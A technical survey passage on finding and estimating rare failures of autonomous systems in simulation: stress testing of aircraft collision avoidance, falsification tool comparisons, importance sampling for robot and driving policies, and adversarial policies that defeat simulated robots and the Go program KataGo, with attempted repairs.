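Bayesian optimization usually treats a whole run as one point. Tree search builds the run step by step, so it can try many continuations of a promising beginning. Adaptive stress testing uses this idea to look for the most likely failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, let a reinforcement learning program, one that learns from rewards by trial and error, choose the disturbance at each time step. Its reward has three parts:

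- At each step before the end, the logarithm of the disturbance's probability.
- If the run ends in failure, a fixed bonus.
- If the run ends without failure, a penalty equal to the miss distance.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most probable failing run scores highest among failing runs. A disturbance with a probability of one in 100 lowers the score by 4.6 points, and one with a probability of one in 1,000 lowers it by 6.9. The bonus for failure must be large enough that any failing run scores higher than any safe run.

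Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. They received it as a compiled program with a hidden internal state, so the search could not save the simulation's state and return to it later. Instead, the search chose the seed for the simulator's random numbers at each step, since the same seeds always reproduce the same run. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) gives another reason for using seeds: explicitly controlling each of the simulator's sensor, aircraft and pilot models would be complicated.

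At each point in the tree, the search picks the seed with the highest value of *Q* + *c*√(ln *N*/*n*), where *Q* is the average reward that followed that seed, *n* is the number of times the search has tried it, *N* is the number of visits to that point and *c* is a constant. The second term favours seeds that the search has tried less often. The search occasionally adds a new random seed, and when it leaves the tree it finishes the run with random seeds.

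The failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found a failure in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters, using 2,000 iterations for each, and in 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters, using 1,000 iterations for each. Plain Monte Carlo found none in the two-aircraft encounters with the same computing time.

The 18% figure is the share of encounters in which the search found a sequence of pilot manoeuvres that led to a near collision, not a failure probability. For the other 82 encounters, Lee and colleagues say it is unclear whether no near collision was possible or the search missed it. They also quote a plain simulation of nearly 6 million encounters, in which a later version of ACAS X had a near collision about 1.7 times in 10,000, roughly a thousandth of the 18% figure.

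Many of the failures needed manoeuvres that pilots rarely make, such as suddenly climbing toward an aircraft about to pass overhead. A more useful failure involved three aircraft. The aircraft coordinate in pairs, and in rare cases all three received conflicting messages and the system issued them all instructions to hold the same climb rate. The ACAS X developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

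Lee and colleagues then ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, side by side and rewarded the search for making only one of them fail. They searched 2,700 encounters for each kind of failure and kept the ten best runs from each encounter. ACAS X alone failed in 28 runs from 10 encounters, and TCAS alone failed in 39 runs from 22 encounters. This agrees with plain simulations in which ACAS X was safer. TCAS looks 39% worse when counting runs and more than twice as bad when counting encounters.

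### Search tools compared

The yearly ARCH-COMP competition includes a category for tools that look for violations of temporal logic requirements. Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, compared eight tools with uniform random sampling. Each tool had ten trials per requirement and at most 1,500 simulations per trial. The table shows four requirements from the part of the competition that fixed the input format. Each cell gives the number of successful trials, with the mean number of simulations per success in brackets.

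| Requirement | Random sampling | Simulated annealing | Reinforcement learning | Tree search | Language model | Bayesian optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine stays below 4,750 rpm for 10 s | 10 (19) | 10 (83) | 10 (21) | 7 (52) | 10 (1) | 10 (14) |
| A rule about gaps in a line of five cars | 10 (37) | 10 (92) | 10 (5) | 10 (52) | 7 (251) | 10 (32) |
| If the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 s, speed stays below 50 for the first 8 s | 10 (472) | 9 (294) | 10 (53) | 10 (252) | 9 (317) | 6 (782) |
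| Speed stays below 120 for 20 s | 0 | 0 | 10 (31) | 8 (473) | 10 (1) | 5 (1,132) |

Random sampling did surprisingly well. In the fixed-format part, it broke 15 of the 29 requirements in all ten trials. A requirement that random sampling breaks after 472 simulations on average fails on about one input in 472, which is not rare. Guided search has a clear advantage only on harder requirements, such as the one in the last row. Another rule about the five cars was never broken by random sampling, but reinforcement learning and tree search each broke it in eight trials.

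Reinforcement learning had the best record among the tools in the table. It succeeded in all ten trials on 15 of the 16 requirements it attempted, even though its team limited it to 100 simulations per trial. One likely reason is that it gets feedback at each step of a run, while most other tools get one score at the end.

The language model, a version of GPT-5 that was nearly a year old when the results came out, found a way to break the speed rule on its first try every time. Its prompts kept the original signal names, and "throttle" and "brake" make it easy to guess how to make a car go fast. The simulated annealing tool failed in all ten trials, even though its team had written a score by hand that rewarded full throttle and no braking. The language model did worse than random sampling on the rule about gaps, where the answer is less obvious.

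These results don't show whether local or global search is better. The tree search tool combines the two, using the tree to choose which part of the rule to attack and a local optimizer to try to violate it. Bayesian optimization had to split its 1,500 simulations among all of a system's requirements, which partly explains its weak results. Teams also ran their own tools, in some cases with settings tuned for each requirement, and Khandait and colleagues declined to name a winner.

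### Turning the surrogate into a probability

By the end of a Bayesian optimization, the tester has a surrogate that covers the entire input space. Moss and colleagues use it to estimate the failure probability, in a method they call Bayesian Safety Validation. Their surrogate learns from passes and failures alone and predicts a number between 0 and 1 for each input, with anything from 0.5 up counting as a failure. Each round adds three tests, each with its own acquisition rule:

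1. Exploration picks the input where the surrogate is most uncertain.
2. Boundary refinement picks an input where the prediction is close to 0.5, to locate the edge of a failure region.
3. Failure sampling draws an input at random, according to the input distribution, from the region where the surrogate predicts failure.

The first two rules favour likely inputs in early rounds and gradually drop that preference. For policies that behave deterministically, the method then lays a grid of 500 by 500 points over the space, weights each point by its probability under the input distribution and adds up the weight of the predicted failures. This step needs no further simulations. (If the outcome is partly random, the method applies importance weights to the actual test results instead.)

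Moss and colleagues tried the method on three artificial problems with two input variables and known failure probabilities. After 999 tests, its error was below 1% on each. On one of them, plain Monte Carlo found no failures in about 250,000 runs.

They also measured what each rule contributes, which is a cleaner comparison of local and global search than the contest offers. The test problem had two separate square failure regions, and every variant had 90 tests:

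| Rules used | Share of tests that failed | Error in the estimated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration only | 4% | 4% |
| Boundary refinement only | 41% | 94% |
| Failure sampling only | 71% | 22% |
| All three | 30% | 4% |

Boundary refinement, a local search, found many failures but gave a nearly useless estimate. Moss and colleagues say it needs exploration to avoid concentrating on a single failure region. Exploration alone found few failures, but its estimate was almost as good as the one from all three rules together.

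The method was tested in practice on a neural network that finds the runway in camera images during a landing. The inputs were the angle of approach and the distance to the runway, and a failure meant that the network did not detect the runway. Of 999 simulated images, 571 produced a failure. The estimated failure probability was much lower, at 0.58%, because the method had deliberately tested dangerous approaches. There was no true value to check this estimate against. About 17,000 runs without this targeting would have given a reference value with a 10% error.

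The grid is fine enough to add little error, so the accuracy of the estimate depends mostly on the surrogate. The grid calculation gives no error range for the surrogate's mistakes. A surrogate can classify most of the space correctly and still give a poor estimate of the failure probability. On one artificial problem, Moss and colleagues also fitted the surrogate to tests chosen by four simpler schemes, such as random sampling or an even grid. These surrogates classified about 99% of the space correctly, but their estimates of the failure probability were off by 26% to 58%, and the most accurate of the four gave the worst estimate. The misclassified 1% can contain much of the failure probability, and the surrogate will probably label a small failure region safe if no test has sampled it.

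The ARCH-COMP results also cover another surrogate method, Part-X, which divides the input space into boxes, fits local Gaussian processes and gives 95% bounds on the share of the space that fails (a share of volume, which need not match the failure probability). One requirement is that a gearbox that shifts into second gear must stay there for 2.5 seconds. Random sampling found a violation after 74 simulations on average, which suggests that somewhat more than 1% of the space fails. Like random sampling, Part-X found a violation in all ten trials, but its lower and upper 95% bounds on the failing share were both zero.

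Bayesian Safety Validation's grid also limits the method to a few input variables, because six would need about 10¹⁶ points. Moss and colleagues accept that larger problems will need a different way of sampling the surrogate.

### Is one likely failure enough?

Most of these searches end up at a single failure. Gradient search, simulated annealing and ordinary Bayesian optimization all look for the lowest score. Adaptive stress testing doesn't distinguish between worse and milder failures, but once it has found one, it uses the rest of the search to find a more likely path to it. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) calls this tendency the drawback of falsification methods. The aircraft study found varied failures largely because it restarted the search in many different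 encounters.

Lee and colleagues concentrate on likely failures because a search can nearly always find some crash, such as one in which an oncoming car swerves across the road at the last moment, and an engineer learns little from such an unlikely event. A likely failure is more relevant and probably more urgent to fix.

But the most likely single run may not belong to the most likely kind of failure. Suppose a car can crash through one particular sequence of events with a probability of one in a million, or through any of 1,000 similar sequences with a probability of one in 10 million each. The search returns the first, and fixing it removes about 1% of the risk. A second search then returns one of the 1,000. Two rounds are enough if the second fix covers the whole group, but 999 sequences remain if it covers only the one the search returned. Either way, the engineer doesn't learn from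 the search how much risk is left, so repeated searches work better for debugging than for deciding whether to put the car on the road.

Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, tried to sample the whole range of failures instead of searching for a single one. They worked backwards from collisions to estimate the chance of failure from each traffic situation, then chose each disturbance in proportion to its natural probability multiplied by the estimated chance of failure after it. If these estimates were exact, each failure would make up the same share of the sampled failures as it does of natural ones.

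In a simulated left turn with five cars, the new method produced a collision in 22% of runs, compared with 0.11% for plain Monte Carlo. Choosing disturbances uniformly at random produced collisions in 3.3% of runs, but those collisions were far less likely to occur naturally. Their average log-likelihood was −7.4, compared with −0.9 for the new method and −0.4 for plain Monte Carlo. To keep the calculation manageable, the experiment allowed only one of the other four cars to deviate from normal driving at each time step. This cut the possible disturbances per step from 2,401 to 28 but excluded every crash that requires two drivers to make a mistake at the same moment.

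## Simulator experiments that estimate how often a policy fails

The humanoid policy that Uesato and colleagues tested fell about once in 110,000 rollouts, after fewer than 300,000 rollouts of training. Failures this rare give a tester very little data for building a proposal distribution. The cross-entropy method needs a score that separates near-failures from safe runs, but Uesato and colleagues recorded only whether the humanoid fell. A surrogate like the one Moss and colleagues use can learn from passes and failures alone, but only with a few input variables. Uesato and colleagues estimated that fitting a proposal to the finished policy's own falls would take far more than 300,000 rollouts. They instead used the logs of the policy's training, because its earlier versions had fallen often.

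### Learning from weaker versions of the policy

The logs record each training rollout's starting condition, how far training had progressed, how much random noise the training procedure was adding to the policy's actions, and whether the rollout failed. Uesato and colleagues dropped the earliest data, from when the policy failed very often, and trained a neural network on the last 200,000 rollouts to predict the chance of failure from the first three items. Setting the training-progress input to the final stage gives a prediction for the finished policy.

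These predictions can be useful even when their absolute values are far off. Suppose the chance of failure is the difficulty of the starting pose multiplied by the weakness of the policy. If earlier versions of the policy are 1,000 times weaker, they give the network 1,000 times as many falls from which to learn which poses are difficult. The network's estimate of the finished policy's weakness may be badly wrong, but that error multiplies every prediction by the same number. It therefore doesn't change how the predictions rank the poses, or the relative probabilities that a proposal distribution built from them assigns to the poses.

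To find a failure, the tester draws 10,000 random poses, runs the policy only from the pose with the highest predicted risk, and repeats with fresh poses until the humanoid falls. The tester also uses the predictor to build a proposal distribution for importance sampling, which estimates the failure probability.

### Where the square root comes from

Recall that the best proposal is proportional to *p*(*x*)·√*f*(*x*), where *f*(*x*) is the chance of failure from input *x*. The proof starts from the variance of one weighted outcome, Σ *p*²*f*/*q* − *P*². Only the sum depends on the proposal, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

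(Σ *p*√*f*)² = (Σ (*p*√*f*/√*q*)·√*q*)² ≤ (Σ *p*²*f*/*q*)·(Σ *q*) = Σ *p*²*f*/*q*,

because the probabilities in *q* add up to one. The left side doesn't depend on *q*, so no proposal can do better than that value. The two sides are equal when *p*√*f*/√*q* is proportional to √*q*, which means that *q* is proportional to *p*√*f*.

Rollouts are most useful where the outcome varies most. An outcome with a small failure chance *f* has a standard deviation of about √*f*, so a pose that is 100 times as likely as another to cause a fall should get about ten times as many rollouts.

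A tester might instead choose poses in proportion to *p*·*f*, so that each appears as often as it contributes to natural failures. If every pose has some chance of causing a fall, this has exactly the same variance as plain Monte Carlo. For example, suppose one pose in 100 leads to a fall 1% of the time and all the others lead to a fall 0.01% of the time. Plain Monte Carlo needs about 500,000 rollouts for a 10% error. The proportional rule starts half of its rollouts from the risky poses and also needs 500,000. The square-root rule starts 9% of them there and needs 300,000. (The two rules coincide if the pose fully determines the outcome.)

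To sample from this proposal, the tester draws a pose from the input distribution and keeps it with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk. Rejecting a pose requires running only the predictor, which takes much less compute than running the simulator. A poor predictor makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, as long as the predicted risk is never zero.

### Finding a failure is much cheaper than estimating the rate

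Uesato and colleagues ran the same comparison on a policy that drives a car in a racing simulator. Twelve numbers define the shape of the track, and hitting a wall counts as a failure. The search figures in the table are medians over five policies.

| Task | Humanoid, plain | Humanoid, guided | Driving, plain | Driving, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find one failure (expected rollouts) | 110,000 | 33 | 1,000 | 5 |
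| Estimate the failure probability within a factor of three, with 95% probability | 510,000 | 15,000 | 11,000 | 750 |

On the humanoid, the predictor cut the number of rollouts needed to find a fall by a factor of about 3,000, but it cut the number needed to estimate the failure rate by a factor of only 34. Even a rough estimate took about 450 times as many rollouts as finding a fall. Estimation takes more rollouts because it has to sample every kind of pose that contributes to the failure rate, while a search can concentrate on the poses predicted to be worst.

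Random testing also takes much longer, averaging 77 hours to produce one fall, compared with 6 minutes for the guided search plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

Uesato and colleagues then tried to pick the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid policy, saved at even intervals during training. After about 500,000 rollouts, plain Monte Carlo had recorded no falls for 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. With the guided estimator, they chose a version more than three times as reliable. Keeping the last version would have been a poor choice because reliability did not improve steadily during training.

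### Do strong policies fail where weak ones did?

The method assumes that the finished policy's failures resemble earlier ones. Uesato and colleagues concede that it is insufficient if the two look nothing alike.

One comparison tests this assumption fairly directly. A simpler search reran the exact poses from which earlier versions had fallen, starting with the most recent. In the median case, it took about 10,000 rollouts to find a fall, far fewer than random testing but far more than the predictor. For one of the five policies, none of the old poses caused a fall any more. Training had evidently fixed many of the particular poses but not the types of pose that cause falls, which the predictor had learned. However, all this evidence comes from successive versions of the same policy. A fault that first appears late in training, perhaps along with a new skill, may have no precedent in the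 logs.

In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) reduce the dependence on old failures by retraining their predictor as the policy improves. They experiment with a four-legged robot and a simulated manipulator. In each round, they use the predictor to choose difficult terrain or forces, train a specialist policy on the results and collect new failures from the updated system. They describe the predictor's output as a ranking score, not a calibrated probability. As in Uesato and colleagues' work, a ranking is enough to choose tests, but the probability estimate must come from the weights.

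The predictor may also rate a dangerous pose as nearly safe and leave it almost unsampled. Uesato and colleagues reply that a predictor trained on weaker policies tends to overestimate risk, and that the humanoid predictor bases its answer on the most similar poses in the training data and raises the predicted risk when none of them is close. Most importantly, they measured the true failure probability separately with 20 million plain rollouts of the humanoid and 5 million of the driving policy. They argue that if the proposal had vastly undersampled some failures, the variance would have been extremely high and the repeated estimates would not have landed so reliably near the true value.

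The last reply is the strongest, but a factor of three is a loose standard because a proposal that missed half of the failure probability could still meet it. The guided estimator also beat plain Monte Carlo with a tighter factor. However, the check needs the millions of plain rollouts that the method is meant to avoid.

They suggest that testers who don't have the resources for such a check run both estimators side by side and use the plain one if it finds at least several failures. This at most doubles the testing required. However, it doesn't reveal an underestimate when plain testing finds no failures, which is when the guided estimate matters most.

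### Cross-entropy on a simulated highway

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applied the cross-entropy method to a much larger input space, with about 500 dimensions. The car under test shares a 2 km stretch of a California highway with five cars driven by neural networks trained to imitate drivers in traffic videos. Each rollout randomly draws the cars' positions and speeds and 404 of the driver network's weights, so that some drivers are riskier than others. A run counts as dangerous if the time to collision drops below a threshold. Under the fitted proposal distribution, the other cars box in the car under test, and the cars behind it are 20% faster.

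For a policy that steers mainly by laser scanner, 100,000 runs from the proposal gave a probability of 19.8 in a million (standard error 8.9) at the strictest threshold. A reference test of 1.3 million plain runs gave 12.4 in a million (standard error 3.1), so the two agree within their standard errors. At a looser threshold, the estimate was 1.08 in 1,000, compared with 1.33 in 1,000 in the reference test, a gap of about 2.5 standard errors.

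O'Kelly and colleagues report that the proposal produced 3 to 10 times as many dangerous runs as plain Monte Carlo and reduced the variance by a factor of 2 to 16. These figures exclude the runs used to fit the proposal, which took 100 rounds of 5,000 runs. If all 600,000 runs, including those used for fitting, had gone to plain Monte Carlo, the standard error at the strictest threshold would have been about 4.5 in a million, half that of the importance sampling estimate.

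A second policy, which drives by camera, needed fewer runs for fitting. Fitting used 20,000 runs, and the estimate used another 50,000. The estimated failure rate was lower than the one from 50,000 plain runs at all four thresholds, and less than half as large at one of them (1.9 compared with 4.3 in 10,000). This policy had no larger reference test, so it is unclear which estimate was closer to the truth.

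### Neural bridge sampling

Splitting discards every run that hasn't reached the next level. Neural bridge sampling replaces this hard cutoff with a gradual penalty. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, multiply the natural probability of each input by e^(−*βd*), where *d* is how far the run is from failing and is zero for failures. When *β* is zero, this is the original input distribution. As *β* grows, only failures keep any appreciable probability. The method raises *β* in stages:

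1. Draw a population of inputs from the input distribution and run the policy on each.
2. Raise *β* as far as possible while keeping enough overlap with the current population.
3. Copy inputs at random, favouring those closer to failure under the new *β*.
4. Move each copy in small steps, using gradients of both the input distribution and the safety score. The first keeps the inputs plausible and the second moves them toward failure.
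5. Estimate how much total probability remains after the increase in *β*, by comparing the old and new populations through a distribution halfway between them (the "bridge").
6. Repeat from step 2 until a large enough share of the population fails, then multiply the estimated ratios together and correct for the inputs that still don't fail.

The "neural" part is a network that maps each population to an approximately standard normal distribution. The mapping makes the small steps more effective in awkwardly shaped regions and increases the overlap between populations, which makes the ratios more accurate.

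In each test, Sinha and colleagues gave every method the same budget, between 50,000 and 100,000 simulator calls. The table shows the root-mean-square relative error over ten trials.

| Test | Failures per 100,000 runs | Plain Monte Carlo | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a small car up a hill | 1.6 | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Rocket landing, first design | 2.3 | 105% | 18% | 10% |
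| Rocket landing, second design | 24 | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Car racing, first policy | about 2.5 | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Car racing, second policy | about 0.95 | 98% | 90% | 35% |

Splitting did worse than plain Monte Carlo on the hill task because the failure region is extremely irregular, and small random steps explore it badly. On the rocket task, whose input is a 100-dimensional sequence of wind gusts, splitting did nearly as well as the new method.

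Sinha and colleagues used 50 million plain runs to get the true values for the hill and the rockets. The racing simulator can take up to a minute per run, so they did only 2 million runs there, which means about 50 failures for the first policy and 19 for the second. For these two policies, they therefore reported only the scatter between trials, which would not reveal a consistent bias. The racing simulator also provides no gradients, so they fitted a Gaussian process surrogate to supply them.

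The two racing policies have almost the same average score, 903 and 899, but in the reference test the first fails about 2.6 times as often as the second. A failure here is a score of 150 or less.

### Proposals that react to the situation

The cross-entropy proposals above fix all of a run's conditions before it starts. Delecki and colleagues instead train a network that takes the current state of the simulation as input and outputs a distribution for the next disturbance. In the pendulum example, it pushes the pendulum in the direction it is already leaning. The importance weight of a run is the product of *p*/*q* over all its steps.

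To train the network, the method compares each run in a stored set with a new run from the current proposal. It replaces the stored run with a probability that depends on the ratio of the two runs' weights, after multiplying each weight by a factor close to one for failures and close to zero for clearly safe runs. It then refits the network to the stored runs and repeats the process. The final estimate uses all the runs, including the early ones.

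Delecki and colleagues tested the method on a pendulum, a car approaching a pedestrian, an aircraft collision avoidance system and a system that stops a fighter jet from hitting the ground. The reference failure probabilities, each estimated from 10 million plain Monte Carlo runs, were between 2 and 7 in 100,000. With 50,000 runs per trial, the method's average absolute error was between 6% and 18%, compared with 28% to 81% for plain Monte Carlo. The smallest of these errors is about as large as the uncertainty in the reference values, since 10 million runs of the pendulum produce only about 200 failures.

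The pendulum can fall left or right, but a state-independent proposal trained with the cross-entropy method learned to push it only one way. As in the earlier two-region example, its estimates were precise but wrong. They were 54% too low on average, with a standard deviation of only 5 percentage points between trials.

### Dense reinforcement learning

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) trained the surrounding traffic to test a self-driving car. The other cars follow models of ordinary driving most of the time. At selected moments, a neural network sets the probability that one of them makes a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in. Importance weights correct the estimated crash rate for these interventions.

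Ordinary reinforcement learning struggles here because, at most moments, the other cars' actions don't matter. Feng and colleagues removed those moments from the training data and linked the critical ones together. In a preliminary test that simply rewarded crashes, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network then learned to cause crashes, while the same algorithm trained on all the data made no progress.

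Learning a good proposal is harder than learning to cause crashes. Training minimizes the variance of the estimate, so a crash with a large weight incurs a large penalty. If the training data comes from the network's current proposal, the network can reduce this penalty by no longer producing the crashes that are hard to evaluate. When Feng and colleagues trained a network this way, it caused more and more crashes during training but underestimated the crash rate. They avoided the problem by collecting all the training data with a fixed proposal that makes the dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time.

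On a simulated two-lane highway, with 400 metres of driving per test, estimating the crash rate to within 30% took about 91,000 tests with the trained traffic and 190 million with plain Monte Carlo, about 2,100 times as many. This comparison leaves out the simulations used to train the traffic. However, Feng and colleagues reused the traffic, without retraining it, to test a second driving model, and it again reduced the number of tests, by a factor of about 1,000.

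The estimate was checked against about 234 million ordinary tests, which had a crash rate of 1.58 in 10 million. That is only about 37 crashes, so the reference rate has a margin of error of about 27% at 90% confidence. This is precise enough to check the overall crash rate. The rates of different types of crash were also compared, but with so few crashes of each type, the comparison could miss a large error in a rarer one.

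### A commercial truck planner

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tests the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck in simulation. A car cuts in front of the truck, and noise distorts the truck's estimate of where the car is. A standard driver model from academic research crashed in 40% of plain runs, while the commercial planner did not crash in any of 2,000.

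They then trained two searches on 1,000 runs each and evaluated each on 300 more. Adaptive stress testing caused a crash in about 95% of the runs, mostly with variations on a single noise pattern. The other search trains a generative network on the noise patterns that bring the truck closest to a collision. It caused nine crashes, but these were more varied and resulted from noise that was much more likely to occur. In four of the nine, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the collision.

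Despite the title, Warner and colleagues did not use weights to turn these results into a failure probability. The 2,000 plain runs give an upper bound of 0.15% by the 3/*n* rule. This bound applies only to the chosen noise, which represents the worst sensor that would still meet a safety requirement. A better sensor should produce fewer crashes.

### What the simulator leaves out

Agreement with a brute-force test shows that a method has correctly estimated the failure probability in the simulator. It can't reveal errors in the simulator, because both estimates come from that same simulator. Suppose a car crashes only when the driver ahead brakes suddenly, and simulated drivers do this a tenth as often as real ones. Both methods will then estimate a crash rate ten times too low, and more runs will only narrow the error range around the wrong value.

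O'Kelly and colleagues say that their estimated failure probability is meaningful only to the extent that the traffic model can be estimated from data. The videos they used show how people drive around each other, not how they react to a self-driving car. They argue, correctly, that an inaccurate model can still lead the search to dangerous situations, but it gives those situations the wrong weights in the estimate, so a counterexample found this way may be useful even when the estimated failure rate is not.

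A small change in the input distribution can make a verified controller fail. Other researchers had formally proved that a controller for a hill-climbing car meets its target from every starting position in a given range, provided that the car starts at rest. When Sinha and colleagues added a small random starting speed, the controller failed 1.6 times in 100,000. They warn that a gap between the simulated and real distributions could lead to overconfidence in the system.

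Feng and colleagues tested a real car on two tracks, surrounding it with simulated traffic. The estimated crash rate settled to within 30% after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. They calculated that plain testing would have needed more than 20 million tests on each track, so they did not check their estimates against it. To keep the number of tests manageable, they replaced their detailed traffic model with a simpler one. The car received the positions of the simulated vehicles by radio, so the tests could not count crashes caused by its own sensors failing to detect another vehicle.

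## Experiments in which one policy is trained to defeat another

The simulated traffic in the experiments above followed models of ordinary driving. Such models help little when the other party wants the policy to fail, as an opponent in a game does. In that case, researchers can train a second policy to beat the first. They call the policy under test the victim and the trained opponent an adversarial policy, or adversary.

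The adversary learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward for winning and a penalty for losing. It can take only the actions available to any opponent, such as moving its own body or placing a stone on the board. It can't change the victim's network or directly alter what the victim observes.

The testers freeze the victim, so it doesn't learn from its defeats. Since the victim then responds to each situation with fixed probabilities, they can treat it as part of the adversary's environment. This turns a two-player game into a one-player problem, and a standard learning algorithm can search for the best counter-strategy. The search is local, and each "input" is everything the adversary does in a game.

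### Robots that win by lying down

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, attacked simulated robots that play two-player games such as sumo wrestling and penalty kicks. The victims had learned by self-play, training against earlier versions of their opponents for at least 680 million time steps. Each adversary trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% as many, which took about eight hours on four processor cores.

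In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. A normal blocker wins 47% of games, while an adversary trained to defeat the runner wins 86%, although it never stands up. It drops to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner falls over without being touched.

The runner doesn't fall over at just any strange sight. Blockers that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of games. To find out whether the adversary's posture was responsible, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's observation of its opponent with a fixed, typical position. The blind runner did worse against the normal blocker but almost always beat the adversary:

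| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the blind runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% or less |

They also recorded the victims' activations, the numbers a network computes internally, and fitted a statistical model to the activations from games against a normal opponent. Under this model, activations from games against the adversary were the least likely. Activations from games against a randomly moving opponent were only slightly more likely, yet that opponent hardly ever won the blocking game. Unusual activations alone therefore don't explain the defeats.

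The attack was less reliable in sumo, where a player that falls over loses. The adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against the other two victims the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less than the best normal opponents. The adversary did much worse when both players had four legs. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the adversary having fewer joint positions with which to influence what the victim sees (15 instead of 24). But a four-legged robot is presumably also harder to topple, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

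### Superhuman Go programs

These robots were not very good at their games, so perhaps only weak policies fail this way. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. In Go, two players take turns placing stones, capture enemy stones by surrounding them and try to control more of the board.

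KataGo combines a neural network trained by self-play with a search through possible continuations. Its search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that at 4,096 visits KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

The adversary in "Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" searches ahead, as the Go program KataGo does, and uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It starts with random weights and would lose every game to the full program, so it first plays an early version of KataGo. Each time it wins often enough, it moves on to a later version, and eventually to versions that search more.

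The first adversary cost 0.13% as much computing power to train as KataGo and won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. It tricks KataGo into passing while the adversary is ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Human players would score the same board differently, which makes the win look like a technicality. Wang and colleagues answer that KataGo had trained under these rules and that its options for human-style play were off. They then prohibited KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. (The patch had a flaw of its own. It forced KataGo to move in positions where it should have passed, and another adversary learned to exploit that.)

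A second adversary, trained against the patched program, found a much more serious weakness. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. This cyclic attack won 97% of games against the unpatched program at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move, the attack still won 36 of 50 games (95% confidence interval about 58% to 84%). The extra search probably helped, but KataGo remained highly vulnerable.

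Training this adversary took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo. It loses to human amateurs, so its wins against KataGo come from exploiting a specific weakness rather than from playing Go well.

Other Go programs share the weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman. Those rates are low, but an ordinary player of the adversary's strength would have practically no chance against either program. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the attack against several more programs.

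### Attempts to repair the weakness

Gleave and colleagues tried to repair their robot runner by training it further against the adversary, and the adversary's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. They then trained a new adversary against the repaired runner, and it won at least as often as the first one had. The new adversary had to use a different method, which was to trip the runner by lying in its path.

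In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in Go. KataGo's developer had introduced the first in December 2022 by starting a small share of self-play games from positions typical of the cyclic attack. For the second, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds. For the third, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's, in case the convolutional design caused the weakness.

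The table shows the results of attacks on each victim. The compute column shows the compute used to train the adversary, including any earlier adversary it started from, as a share of the victim's training compute.

| Defence | Attack | Victim's visits | Compute | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original cyclic attack | 4,096 | 10% | 97% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 6% | 91% |
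| Added positions, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic attack | 65,536 | 13% | 27% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic attack | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Adversary trained separately | 512 | 5% | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic attack | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

(The first row shows 10% and not 14% because Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of KataGo's own training cost.)

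Each repair worked against the attack it was made for. With the added positions, KataGo became nearly immune to the original adversary. After nine rounds, the final network lost only a few percent of its games to the earlier adversaries. But retraining the adversary restored much of its success, usually with another version of the ring. The new versions differ in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it. People find these differences minor and can defend against every version in the same way, but the networks did not learn a general defence.

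In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and then can't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. It makes this mistake even though one of its network's inputs marks the moves that this rule forbids. People find this attack harder to copy than the cyclic one. A researcher won with it by hand against KataGo at a single visit, but *Adversarial policies in Go*, a collection of the game records, notes that the attacker must be more precise when KataGo searches more.

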